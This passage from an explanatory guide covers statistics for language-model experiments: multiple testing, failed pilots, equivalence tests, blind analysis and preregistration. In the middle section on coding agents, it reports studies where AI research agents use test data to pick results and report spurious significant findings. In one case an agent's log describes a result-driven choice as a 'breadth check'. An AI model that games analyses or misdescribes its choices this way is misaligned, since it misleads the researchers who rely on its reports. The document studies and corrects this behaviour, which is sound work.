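The same thing happens when the sycophancy researcher compares four wordings with the same set of responses generated without the instruction. At the one-sided 2.5% level, four independent tests would give at least one false positive 9.6% of the time. Sharing the baseline lowers this to about 8%.

Bonferroni remains valid for related tests but is slightly too strict. In the simulation by Mandujano Reyes, it gave a rate of 4.2%. To avoid this excess strictness, she can use the shuffling test from the previous section and record the largest estimated effect in each shuffle instead of the median. The value that only 2.5% of shuffles exceed is her corrected threshold for every wording, and it reflects the actual dependence between the wordings.

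Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models of about seven billion parameters on 1,497 questions. Of the 15 pairs, five differed significantly without a correction and three after either Bonferroni or Holm. Benjamini–Hochberg would have kept all five. One of those three narrowly failed under a second, equally reasonable analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

An earlier version of the same paper corrected some results twice. Statistical software often prints p-values already adjusted for the number of comparisons, here by Tukey's method. These should be compared with the ordinary 0.05 limit, but the faulty code compared them with the Bonferroni limit, which corrects for the same comparisons again. For one pair, the raw p-value was 0.002 and the adjusted one 0.025. Each is significant against its own limit (0.0033 for the raw value and 0.05 for the adjusted one),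 but 0.025 is not significant against 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes discovered the mistake only by recalculating the raw p-values from the test statistics. The mistake is easy to make, and nobody is likely to look for it because it produces cautious results.

### When nobody knows how many tests there were

Every method so far requires knowing how many analyses were run. A coding agent (a language model that reads files and writes and runs its own analysis code) can try dozens of analyses in minutes and report only one. If the sycophancy researcher gives such an agent her 800 pairs of responses and asks what the instruction does, she may get back a single p-value for medical claims from users who mention their profession.

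*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) audits Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects without human help. Both attempt a project several times and use an internal scoring step to choose which attempt to write up. A sound system would base this choice on training and validation data and keep the test data for a single final check.

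Luo and colleagues tested whether the scoring step responds to test results. They took five attempts that ranked in the same order on every measure, then reversed only the test results, so that the best attempt in training had the worst test result. If the scoring step ignored test results, its choices would have stayed the same. In both systems, it favoured attempts with strong test results even when their training or validation results were weak.

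These flaws were hard to detect from the finished papers alone. An automated auditor judged whether a project contained them with 51% accuracy when given only the paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend that journals and conferences require authors to submit logs and code.

The systems in that audit used models that are now old, but newer agents also select which results to report. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a trial of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. They asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, subgroup and statistical model. Four leading agents reported a significant result in between 54% and 98% of the simulated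 data sets. Claude Opus 5.5 was at the lower end, GPT-6.1-Sol reached 88%, and GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 data sets.

The number of outcomes alone can't explain the highest figure. Eighteen independent tests would give at least one false positive only 60% of the time, so the choice of subgroups and models must account for much of the rest. The tests themselves were sound. Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's final programs on new data without effects and found false positive rates between 4.1% and 5.9%.

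The agents sometimes corrected their own p-values for the number of analyses they had tried. Gunsilius and colleagues report that this does not restore the error rate, because the set of tests an agent corrects for depends on the data. Suppose an agent tests one outcome after another, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests so far, and stops as soon as the product is below 0.05. If it stops at the third outcome, its correction for three tests looks valid, but with different data it would have continued to the tenth. With 18 independent outcomes and no effects, this agent reports a false positive 16% of the time.

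### Replaying the agent

A human analyst cannot forget what she found and start again, but an agent can. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly the agent's choice depended on the result. Suppose the agent reports a p-value of 0.01 for medical claims. The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. She draws many random subsets of the data, each perhaps a tenth of the full size.
2. She runs the agent's final program on each subset and sorts the subsets into those with a p-value of at most 0.01 and those with a larger one.
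3. She gives subsets from both groups to fresh copies of the agent with the original prompt, and counts how often each copy chooses the same analysis.

Call the original p-value u, the share of copies that choose the same analysis in the favourable group $a_1$, and the share in the other group $a_0$. If the effect is zero, a p-value at or below u has probability u. By Bayes' rule, its probability among the cases in which the agent picks this analysis is

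$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

She can correct the p-value without knowing what else the agent tried. If the agent chooses the medical analysis equally often in the favourable subsets and the others, the p-value stays at 0.01. If it chooses it in 40% of the favourable subsets and 10% of the others, the corrected value is 0.004/0.103 = 0.039.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna was asked to find a compelling result about immigration and support for welfare in survey data from 46 countries. It ran the same regression on six outcomes, which its log described as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", then picked the outcome with the clearest estimate (p = 0.0123). On replay, it chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 others, which raises the p-value to 0.030. Multiplying the original p-value by six, the number of outcomes tested,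 would have given 0.074. The replay correction was smaller because the agent's choice depended only partly on significance.

Applied to the simulated trials without effects, the method reduced Luna's false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%, with 640 replays for each data set. On data from three published studies with an invented or reshuffled treatment, it reduced the rate from 97% to 5.9%. These are good results, but they come with a list of assumptions:

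- The human fixes the prompt in advance. If the researcher reads the first result and tells the agent to look at medical claims, the replays leave out her own selection.
- The agent's program is correct, and the agent describes its analysis accurately and recognises the same analysis when it meets it again. Gunsilius and colleagues label this assumption "trust your agent".
- The p-value would have been valid if someone had chosen the analysis beforehand.
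- The sampling units are independent. Items about the same false claim have to stay together when she draws the subsets.
- The agent selects on small subsets about as strongly as on the full data. A tenth of 800 items is 80, and an agent may well look for different things in 80 items.
- The agent chooses the same analysis often enough to measure.

The last assumption is hard to satisfy with an open request. In the simulated trials, the copies chose the original analysis in 10% of the favourable subsets and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of the 99 data sets, no copy chose the original analysis again, so Gunsilius and colleagues had no estimate and counted the result as not significant.

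The correction also reduces power. When the simulated programme truly raised employment by 6.2 pp, the replay test was significant in 49.5% of data sets. Luna's chosen analyses, run on new data with the same effect, were significant in 67.9%, and a pre-specified test of employment was significant in 78.8%. With an effect of 9.6 pp, the three figures were 87.9%, 98.0% and 99.0%.

Economists need replays because they can't run the same survey or trial again. The sycophancy researcher can let the agent search one set of items freely, then run its final program once on 800 held-out items. This has more statistical power than the replay test and requires one run of a script instead of hundreds of agent sessions.

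## What should be done when an early run fails?

Suppose the pilot shows no reduction in sycophancy. The scoring may be broken, the instruction may never have reached the model, 50 items may be too few to detect a reduction, or the instruction may have little or no effect. Only the last counts against the instruction, and each calls for a different next step.

| Possible cause | Check | Next step |
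|---|---|---|
| Broken procedure | Try an intervention that is certain to work | Repair and repeat |
| Instruction not delivered as intended | Read the logged prompts and see whether the responses differ at all | Deliver it properly and repeat |
| Too few items | See whether the interval still includes the hoped-for effect | Run more items |
| Small or absent effect | See whether the interval excludes the smallest effect that matters | Report it, then stop or change the idea |

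She should check the procedure and the delivery first, because no confidence interval will reveal a broken parser.

### Did the run test the instruction at all?

A positive control is an intervention that is certain to work. The researcher could tell the model to contradict everything the user says, which should bring a sycophancy rate of 30% close to zero. Nearly every 50-item run would detect a drop that large, even though a run of that size has only 11% power to detect a 5 pp effect. If the rate hardly moves, the fault probably lies in her set-up, and she has learned nothing about the instruction from the pilot. Passing this check is weaker evidence about the set-up than failing it, because a judge that recognises blunt contradiction may still miss a polite correction.

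A researcher can check the logged prompts to see whether the model received an instruction. Fine-tuning and activation steering don't appear in those logs, so she has to confirm that the software loaded the new weights or adjusted the activations where she intended.

She can also test whether the instruction changed anything. She gives a colleague a few labelled examples, then shows them 50 pairs of responses in random order. For each pair, she asks which response came from the model with the instruction. Someone who guesses has less than a 2% chance of getting 33 or more right. The sycophancy scores are a poorer guide because, with the variances assumed earlier, two runs without the instruction would give different scores on seven or eight of the 50 items.

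If the colleague can't tell the responses apart but the logs show that the instruction reached the model, the model probably didn't follow it. In that case, the intervention itself failed, and repeating the run won't help.

The responses may also differ in the wrong way. Seetahul and colleagues recommend checking that a manipulation mainly affects its target, such as anger, and not something related, such as arousal. An instruction against sycophancy could make the model contrary in general, so she should include some true claims and see whether the model starts to dispute those too.

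A large sample doesn't replace these checks. *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* criticises a preregistered replication by 39 research teams for not mentioning any pilot or pretest. If such a study finds no effect, readers can't easily tell whether the theory is wrong or the manipulation didn't work.

### Too few items, or too small an effect?

Once the run has passed these checks, the interval can help distinguish between the two remaining explanations. Suppose the estimate is −1 pp, a slight rise in sycophancy. (A 50-item run can only give multiples of 2 pp, but using the same estimate for both sizes makes them easier to compare.) With 50 items, the 90% interval runs from about −13 to +11 pp. This includes the hoped-for 5 pp reduction, so the pilot has not shown that the instruction fails. With 800 items, the interval runs from about −4 to +2 pp, which excludes a 5 pp reduction.

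A non-significant result alone can't show that an effect is absent, because any sufficiently small study will produce one. Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first sets a margin, here the 5 pp that she chose as the smallest effect worth having. She then assumes that the true effect is at least as large as the margin and asks whether the data contradict this. As the effect could lie beyond the margin in either direction, she does two one-sided tests:

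$$\frac{5-(-1)}{1.77}\approx 3.4,\qquad \frac{-1-(-5)}{1.77}\approx 2.3.$$

Each result is the distance from the estimate to one end of the margin, in standard errors. Both exceed 1.645, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so she can conclude that the effect lies between −5 and +5 pp. This is the same as checking that the 90% interval fits inside the margin, since each test leaves 5% on its own side. If she only wants to rule out a useful benefit, not harm, the first test is enough.

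Significance and equivalence are separate questions, so a run can have four kinds of outcome:

| Estimate | Items | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 800 | 2.1 to 7.9 pp | The instruction works, perhaps by less than 5 pp |
| 3 pp | 800 | 0.1 to 5.9 pp | Undecided at her 2.5% level |
| −1 pp | 800 | −3.9 to 1.9 pp | Any effect is smaller than 5 pp |
| 2 pp | 3,200 | 0.5 to 3.5 pp | The instruction works, but by too little to matter |

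She has to set the margin before the run. If she set it after seeing the second result, she could always choose one wide enough to announce that the instruction has no meaningful effect, in this case 6 pp.

A 50-item pilot can't pass this test with a margin of 5 pp, because its interval extends nearly 12 pp on either side of the estimate. Even if the estimate were exactly zero, she would need about 270 items to pass. To have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true effect is zero, she would need about 860. To support the claim that an instruction doesn't work, she therefore has to follow a failed pilot with a run about as large as one that would support the claim that it does.

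### Bugs that nobody looks for after a good result

A researcher who was hoping for 5 pp and gets −1 will naturally check her code for bugs, but she might not have checked it if she had got 6 pp. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the same habit among physicists, who look for bugs when a result disagrees with accepted theory and stop when it agrees. According to that text, they should instead stop when they honestly believe that no substantial bias remains.

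Suppose 1,000 teams each test a useless instruction on 800 items. In 100 projects, a scoring fault adds 5 pp to the measured reduction, and in another 100 a fault subtracts 5 pp. If nobody looked for faults, they would cancel out in the average. Now suppose every team looks for faults only after a non-significant result, and always finds them. The teams remove all 100 faults that subtracted 5 pp, but 81 of the 100 that added 5 pp remain because those results were significant. The average measured reduction is now 0.4 pp too high. Just over 100 of the instructions seem to work, compared with 25 if every team had checked its code whatever its result.

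Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested whether people search in this one-sided way. Candidates for research jobs at the World Bank read about six school programmes that had raised test scores, then analysed data from an imaginary seventh. In that data, the number 99 stood for a missing score, as the accompanying notes explained. Candidates who left the 99s in found a clear effect where there was almost none. This false effect was harmful for a randomly assigned half of the candidates, contradicting what they had read, and beneficial for the other half.

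The unexpected result made candidates about 1.4 percentage points, or nearly a fifth, more likely to notice the error, but the evidence is suggestive, not strong. Ferman and Finamor's planned comparison gave an estimate of 1.0 pp, which was far from significant. The estimate became more precise only when they added a second comparison that they had thought of afterwards, and even then the two-sided p-value was 0.051. More than nine in ten candidates missed the error on the first question whichever result they saw, so surprise is an unreliable way to find mistakes.

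The simplest protection is a fixed list of checks that the researcher writes before the run and applies to every result. For example, she might check that the instruction appears in every logged prompt, that the software can read at least 95% of the responses in each condition, and that the positive control lowers sycophancy by at least 20 pp. She discards the run if any check fails and keeps it if they all pass, whether or not she likes the result.

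A list can't anticipate every fault, so physicists also debug without seeing the answer. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, describes how the KTeV experiment hid its result from its own team. The software displayed

$$\text{displayed result}=\pm 1\times\text{true result}+C,$$

where a random number generator had picked the sign and the constant C, and the team knew neither. Because of the unknown sign, they couldn't tell which way a correction moved the result. They revealed the true value only a week before announcing it.

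The sycophancy researcher can add this to her script in a few lines. She then repairs the parser and settles the exclusions before revealing the estimate. As with the blinded count of changed scores, if she wants to read responses closely, she should use separate items that she will discard.

*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) warns that blinding can severely inhibit the search for systematic errors and can prevent the study of unexpected events. If a gross fault appears once the result is visible, the researcher should correct it and report the correction. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) describes an unwritten rule that analysts should change nothing after unblinding unless people would think them stupid not to.

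The evidence that blinding makes results more accurate is mostly indirect. Roodman points to a set of particle lifetime measurements that agree so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5% of the time. This suggests that physicists steered towards the expected value, but it doesn't show which measurements were affected.

In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, 120 teams analysed the same data. Teams that developed their analysis on altered data departed from their plans less often than teams that preregistered, and both methods took about the same time. The comparison did not assess whether the teams' conclusions were correct. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who argue for wider use of blinding, also say that future research should test how well it works.

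### Five versions and one success

After a real failure, most researchers change the intervention and try again. Suppose she writes five versions of the instruction, one after another, and tests each once on 800 new items at the 2.5% level. If none of them works, the probability of at least one success is

$$1-0.975^5\approx 11.9\%.$$

The chance that at least one useless version succeeds is 22% with ten versions and 40% with 20. A researcher who keeps testing useless versions until one succeeds will need 40 on average. That takes 32,000 items, which may cost very little.

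If she had compared all five in pilots and taken one into a single confirmatory run on new items, the rate would have stayed at 2.5%. If she gives each version a full test, she can limit herself to five and test each at 0.5%. If she doesn't want to set a limit, she can test each version at half of what remains of the 2.5%, so the first is tested at 1.25%, the second at 0.625%, and so on, and the total never exceeds 2.5%.

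She can also rerun any successful version on another 800 items and require it to succeed again. The chance that any of five useless versions would pass both tests is then only 0.3%, while a version with a true effect of 5 percentage points would pass both about 65% of the time.

Whether a changed intervention is a new hypothesis depends on what the researcher would have claimed if the earlier one had worked. If she would have written that "telling a model to avoid sycophancy works" after the first wording succeeded, then its failure is evidence against that claim, and a reworded instruction is another attempt at the same claim. Fine-tuning the model on examples of polite disagreement is a different hypothesis, and the instruction's failure is little evidence against it. If the instruction never reached the model, the run tested nothing and doesn't count as an attempt. But she can exclude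 the run only if she found the problem with a check that she would also have applied to a successful run.

Earlier failures can change how a later success should be interpreted. Suppose the five versions reduced sycophancy by −1, 1, 0, 2 and 4 pp. A reader who saw only the fifth result, which has a p-value of 0.012, would expect an effect of 4 pp. But the five results have a standard deviation of 1.9 pp, barely more than the 1.8 pp that sampling error alone would produce. They are therefore compatible with all five versions having the same true effect, estimated at about 1.2 pp (95% interval about −0.3 to 2.8).

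A short table is enough to report such a sequence. This one describes a different, shorter search:

| Run | Change | Items | Reduction (90% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First wording | 50 | 2 pp (−10 to 14) | Void, scaffold had removed the instruction |
| 2 | Scaffold repaired | 50 | −2 pp (−14 to 10) | Undecided |
| 3 | None | 800 | −1 pp (−4 to 2) | 5 pp excluded |
| 4 | Model told to check the claim first | 800 | 5 pp (2 to 8) | Significant |
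| 5 | None | 800 | 4 pp (1 to 7) | Significant |

She can now write that the second of two wordings reduced sycophancy in two separate runs, and that the first did not reduce it by 5 percentage points. As with any pilot, whether she may combine run 2 with run 3 depends on the rules she set beforehand.

### What happens to failed pilots in psychology

The best available evidence on unreported pilots is *Piloting Practices Across Psychological Sub-Disciplines* (Bochynska, Zygar-Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 135 psychology researchers for the Pilot Reporting Task Force. Of the 119 who run pilots, 58 had abandoned a study at the pilot stage, and most of those did nothing with the data. Asked how they decide to move from piloting to the main study, 46 of 113 said that the method was working, and 26 gave answers along the lines of "findings as expected". The second reason is worrying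 because it means that whether the main study goes ahead depends on a favourable pilot result.

These figures come from volunteers. *A call for greater transparency in piloting* (Handley-Miner, Bochynska and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who care about piloting may be overrepresented among them, and that no definitive data show how many published studies had unreported pilots.

Fear of criticism seems to be a large part of the problem. When asked what makes reporting hard, 52 of 116 respondents mentioned negative reactions. Yet only two of 135 said they would think less of an article whose study had changed after a pilot, and 52 said they would think more of it. People may be kinder in a survey than in peer review, but the difference between the reactions people fear and the ones respondents reported is large.

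Handley-Miner and colleagues propose simple reporting templates, clear journal guidelines and, in the meantime, a short statement in every paper. Authors would acknowledge all pilots or state that there were none, describe what they changed as a result, and share materials and data where possible. In their hypothetical example, a team uses a pilot to choose 16 of 24 short stories and leaves out the main outcome measure so that its results can't influence the choice. The sycophancy researcher can likewise choose items that are clear and plainly false before she runs any of them with the instruction.

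Seetahul and colleagues, also from the Task Force, say that authors should report a pilot whenever they use it as evidence for a substantive choice in the main study. SIPS's *How to create an accessible guide to piloting practices in psychology?* (2026), the description of a session at a psychology conference in May 2026, notes that piloting practices still lack concrete guidance.

### Two failures worth publishing

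Christian and Mazor tested an instruction against sycophancy that failed to change Qwen2.5-7B's behavior and biased GPT-4.1 against the user. If they had measured only how often GPT-4.1 agreed with the user, the instruction would have looked successful. Averaging the two models' results could have suggested a weak effect, although neither model had become fair. Because they reported the two failures separately, later researchers know to test for overcorrection, which is why the sycophancy evaluation includes true claims.

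Kotte's failed attempt to correct labelling errors with different prompts is also useful to someone whose judge flags too many responses. She might otherwise spend a week rewording the judge's prompt. Knowing of this result, she would compare the judge with human labels early on and be readier to replace it. The result covers three small models, so it doesn't show that rewording never helps.

### Do readers need to hear about every failed run?

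A reasonable objection to a full record is that it would overwhelm the reader. In the survey by Bochynska and colleagues, 23 of 116 respondents said it was difficult to find the right amount of detail. The problem is worse with language models, because a researcher may start 100 runs in a day and half of them may crash.

A researcher can sort early runs by what she learned from them. If a run crashed before she saw any scores, it could not have influenced her choice of result, and a line in an automatic log is enough. If she saw the effect and based a decision on it, the paper should include the run, at least as part of a count. For example, "We tested five wordings on 800 items each, and one succeeded" lets readers work out the 12% chance of at least one false positive. Runs that tested the same claim as the final one should each have a row in a table, with an estimate and an interval.

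The researcher can publish the complete log in a public repository. A script can record the time, prompt, model and number of items for every run, including failed ones. She could still leave runs out of the log, so she can also publish the provider's count of her model calls. If the paper accounts for 5,000 responses and the provider counted 40,000, readers can ask about the other 35,000.

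## What does preregistration add when an experiment costs almost nothing?

A log records what a researcher ran, but not what she planned before she saw any results. A preregistration records that plan. In a clinical trial that takes years, writing the plan is a small part of the work. The sycophancy researcher may need longer to fill in the form than to run her 800 items, so she could reasonably ask what she gains from it.

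### What the plan has to fix

Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on language models. Researchers enter the model's exact identifier, because one product name can cover several versions, and the date of access, because a provider may change a model without renaming it. For downloadable models, they also enter a fingerprint of the weights file and any rounding of the weights to save memory. The template also includes the exact wording of every prompt, the decoding settings, and the limits on response length, time and retries. If a model judges the responses, researchers enter its version and prompt, and how they will handle its refusals.

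Researchers then commit to a primary outcome, a test, a decision rule and a way to handle refusals and malformed responses. A researcher could exclude such responses, query the model again or put them in their own category. All three are defensible, and without a prior commitment she might choose whichever gives the best result.

Bias from retries is easy to overlook. Suppose the model agrees with the user 30% of the time with or without the instruction, but the instruction makes a third of those agreements unreadable to the software. If the software retries until it gets a readable response, the measured rate with the instruction is 20/90, or 22%, so the instruction appears to reduce sycophancy by 8 percentage points even though it has no effect.

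In the most unusual part of the template, researchers report their pilot history: how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro gives the example of a researcher who tried fifteen prompts before registering one. This is often a normal part of designing an experiment, but Vaccaro warns that the researcher may have picked the prompt because it gave the expected result, which raises the risk of a false positive. Testing on new items removes this added risk for a claim about that one prompt, so the pilot history matters mainly for broader claims.

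The template also has a staged option for studies whose design depends on a pilot. Before the pilot, the researcher registers the first stage and the rules for what follows each result. In one of Vaccaro's examples, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and uses harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%.

### A registration for the sycophancy study

A plan for the running example fits on about a page:

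| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| History | The researcher tried six wordings on two models, using 40 items that do not appear below. She chose the wording and model with the largest reduction. |
| Claim | This instruction lowers the rate at which this model agrees with users' false factual claims. |
| Model | Full identifier with version date, provider, dates of access |
| Prompts | Attached word for word; the two conditions differ only in the instruction |
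| Decoding | Temperature 1, at most 600 tokens, one response per item and condition |
| Items | 1,400 false claims from one list, one item per claim. A script splits them at random into 50 for the pilot, 100 spares and 1,250 that a colleague keeps sealed. |
| Judge | Full identifier and rubric attached; the judge does not see the instruction |
| Invalid outputs | Up to three retries after a technical error, none after a response. An item that still fails drops out of both conditions. Refusals count as not sycophantic, and the paper gives their number. A person who cannot see the condition labels whatever the judge cannot. |
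| Primary outcome | Average paired difference |
| Test | One-sided at 2.5%, with a 95% interval |
| Stopping | All planned items, one analysis, no extension |
| Pilot data | Not part of the main result |
| Other analyses | Exploratory |

The second stage depends on the pilot. She goes down this list and follows the first row that applies:

| Pilot result | Next step |
|---|---|
| The instruction is missing from a logged prompt | Repair the scaffold and rerun the pilot |
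| The judge disagrees with her blind reading on more than ten of the 100 responses | Revise the rubric and repeat the pilot on 50 spare items; stop after a third failure |
| Without the instruction, the model agrees on fewer than 8 of the 50 items | Switch to a registered list of more tempting claims and repeat the pilot |
| Without the instruction, it agrees on more than 45 | Switch to a registered list of less tempting claims and repeat the pilot |
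| At most 13 scores changed between conditions | Run 800 sealed items |
| More than 13 scores changed | Run all 1,250 |

No row includes the pilot's effect, because 50 items are too few to estimate it well. Every project that passes the checks therefore goes on to the confirmatory run, whether or not the pilot looked promising. The limits should be loose enough that chance rarely triggers them. For example, if the model's true agreement rate without the instruction is 30%, it will agree on fewer than 8 of 50 items less than 1% of the time.

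Vaccaro's form ends with a statement that data collection has not begun. She has already tried out several wordings, so she can make that statement only about the items in the plan.

She can also register her analysis script. *Why does preregistration increase the persuasiveness of evidence?* (Peikert, Ernst and Brandmaier, 2023) recommends writing the plan as a document containing the analysis code, which generates the numbers in the text. The document shows mock results from simulated or pilot data before the study and the real results afterward. Software can then list every difference between the plan and the final report. This suits language model evaluations because the whole experiment is already a script.

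### Why register what anyone can rerun?

In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argue that preregistration works for traditional experiments because their high cost discourages people from trying many versions. They write that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" (quoted by Vaccaro).

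Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can try many versions of an experiment without this showing in the paper. Reviewers of published research can also reanalyse the same literature at almost no cost, and registries for such reviews now have wide support.

Horton and colleagues have a good case when the claim is narrow. A reader who doubts that this instruction works on this model can run 800 new items, and a useless instruction will fail that test 97.5% of the time. That is better evidence than any registration form provides. But somebody has to do the rerun, and it won't reveal the other wordings that failed. Registration only makes it harder to present the winner as the one version tried. It doesn't slow down the search, although Vaccaro's reply might suggest that it does.

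A second objection is that a researcher can explore first and register afterwards. Vaccaro answers that the template calls for the pilot history, and that lying in a public record is riskier than leaving something out of a paper. If she explores on some items and then tests the registered version on new ones, she has done nothing wrong and her error rate is 2.5%. But if she secretly runs five useless versions on the "sealed" items and registers whichever succeeded, her error rate is about 12%, and the registration makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. She can't do this if she registers before the items or the model exist.

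Preregistration can also be used for estimation and prediction, although others object that it favours significance tests. As Vaccaro points out, a plan can specify an interval, a measure of prediction error or a held-out data set as easily as a p-value. The sycophancy researcher could delete the test from her form and promise only to report the estimate and its interval. She would still have to specify the judge and how she will treat refusals, since both can change the estimate.

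Published code usually contains only the final version of the experiment, so it can't replace preregistration, although programmers often think open code is enough. Vaccaro agrees that open code lets others reproduce the result, and the template includes a request for it. But reviewers would have to investigate the result themselves, with little time and at their own expense for the model calls. Rerunning the published code on the published items can also seem to confirm a result that depended largely on a lucky draw of items.

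### Registration for exploratory work

Many researchers see preregistration as a way to separate confirmatory from exploratory research. In the summary of a talk, *Preregistration Distinguishes Between Exploratory and Confirmatory Research?*, Rubin says that this distinction "faces unresolved questions". Rubin also disputes that questionable practices usually inflate error rates.

In the running example, the researcher could register an analysis that is still exploratory, such as a search through nine topics for the one where the instruction works best. If she runs the obvious test of her only hypothesis without registering it, the analysis may be confirmatory, but nobody else can tell.

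Peikert and colleagues therefore justify registration without relying on the distinction. They ask how strongly a reader should believe a hypothesis H after a study reports evidence E for it. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)}{P(H)\,P(E\mid H)+P(\neg H)\,P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

Here P(E | H) is the probability of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true, which corresponds to power, and P(E | ¬H) is the probability of finding it if the hypothesis is false. P(E | ¬H) is at least as high as the test's stated false positive rate, and every undisclosed choice can raise it.

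In their example, the reader gives the hypothesis a 10% chance of being true before the study, which has 80% power. If the reader knows that the false positive rate is 1%, a positive result raises that chance to 90%. A reader who knows nothing about how the researchers reached their result might consider every false positive rate from 1% to 100% equally likely. Averaged over those rates, the chance that the hypothesis is true after a positive result is 22%.

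The same calculation applies to the search through nine topics. With separate items for each topic and a level of 2.5%, at least one useless topic will succeed about 20% of the time. If a reader knows this rate, a success raises their probability from 10% to 31%. If they think the rate could be anything from 20% to 100%, a success raises it only to 15%. Registering the search makes its result more convincing, but still much less convincing than the result of a registered single test.

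Most of the benefit comes from ruling out high error rates, although Peikert and colleagues describe it as a reduction in uncertainty. A reader who knew for certain that the rate was 50% would end up with a 15% belief that the effect is real, lower than the uncertain reader's 22%. Their uncertain reader is also unusually suspicious. If a reader only suspects that the sycophancy researcher tested up to five versions and reported the first success, the false positive rate is 12%, and a real effect would almost certainly show up in one of the five. A success would raise this reader's belief from 10% to about 48%. A registered single test would raise it to 78%, but a reader who already trusts her gains nothing from the registration.

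The psychologists Oberauer and Lewandowsky, whose criticism Peikert and colleagues discuss, reply that neither the order of events nor the researcher's intentions should affect what the data show. Peikert and colleagues agree that it doesn't matter whether the hypothesis or the data came first, only whether the researcher used the data to form the hypothesis. But they maintain that intentions matter. If a researcher meant to try five versions until one worked, her procedure had five chances of a false positive, even if the first one worked. They admit that this reasoning doesn't hold for every kind of hypothesis.

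### Does it work?

Vaccaro writes that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, and cites three comparisons from psychology, but not all of them support that claim.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before the results exist. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Even if every hypothesis were true, studies with 80% power would succeed only 80% of the time, so the 96% rate strongly suggests that many failures went unpublished or were turned into successes.

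*Preregistration in Practice* (van den Akker et al., 2024) contradicts the summary. It compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, and did not find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered ones. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power analysis. The third comparison, by Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), found smaller effects in preregistered studies.

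One possible reason for the disagreement is that an ordinary preregistration doesn't oblige a journal to publish a null result. If journals reject null results, the published studies will look successful whether or not they were preregistered. Vague plans could have the same effect, and so could undisclosed deviations, which Peikert and colleagues describe as common.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of registration. Researchers choose whether to register, and those who do may be more careful, have more money for participants or test riskier ideas. Many registered reports repeat earlier studies because somebody doubted the original result, so we would expect them to fail more often. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with a promise to publish, and the 44% doesn't show which matters more.

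An experiment on preregistration would have to randomly assign researchers to register or not. This would be cheap with coding agents. One could give 200 copies of an agent the same dataset, which contains no real effect, require half of them to commit to an analysis before opening the file, and count the false positives in each half. The result would apply only to agents, since people may respond differently to a commitment.

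### How three papers of late 2026 did it

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested whether language models award different remedies for the same bank complaint when the writer sounds older, richer or better educated. Priest committed five plans and two amendments to version control, which keeps every saved version of a file. The first plan is time-stamped 05:15 on 19 October, and the main analysis of 1,000 new complaints ran at 13:19 that day.

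The next day's study had two stages. At 01:26 Priest registered a pilot with rules for going ahead or stopping, then recorded a "go" at 02:41, registered the second-stage hypotheses at 03:13 and had the results at 04:51. So even two-stage registration need not delay a cheap experiment by more than a few hours.

The paper labels each claim as confirmatory, preregistered secondary, post hoc or exploratory. An appendix gives the outcome of every registered hypothesis, including those that failed. It also records an extension that Priest registered after one comparison came out inconclusive. The extension would have increased the sample from 1,000 to 4,000 complaints, but Priest dropped it twelve minutes later, before generating any new data, because the effects seemed too small to matter. Readers of an ordinary paper would not have learned of the extension.

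*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested whether language models calculate intermediate values internally before they write an answer. A table in the paper gives the status and outcome of dozens of analyses. The table has a useful category between registered and post hoc, called "rule before running", for analyses that Shalev Merin thought of late but decided how to interpret before knowing the result. If the sycophancy researcher decides after her main result to look at medical claims, she can still write down how large a difference would count before she calculates it.

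The table also shows a change in threshold that is easy to miss in the text. The first registered study required a margin of 0.15 and found 0.118, so its result was unclear. Shalev Merin then registered a second study with a threshold of 0.025. Word problems passed this threshold but would have failed the first one. Each plan preceded its own data, but the first result influenced the second threshold, so readers should treat the two studies as one sequence.

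In one of the later studies, the frozen code required 90% accuracy, but the written plan specified 50%. Shalev Merin corrected the code after the first run without changing the statistics. A researcher who registers both text and code should therefore state which takes precedence if they conflict.

In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) asked whether small language models form an internal state that predicts an object's name when they read a description that omits it. The plan was an internal document, and the paper states that it is not in any public registry. A log lists the deviations from the plan. For example, Cárdenas Piepereit removed a control condition from the criterion after six test items, before the full analysis, because it turned out to be unsuitable. The paper reports the verdicts under both the original and the changed criterion, and they agree in all nine cases.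 The first draft omitted a planned check, which Cárdenas Piepereit restored after an internal review.

The same paper shows that a registered result can depend on the choice of statistical method. In one model, the registered test found a significant deficit, but a 95% interval calculated by another method included zero. Cárdenas Piepereit reports the significant result but does not treat it as refuting the hypothesis.

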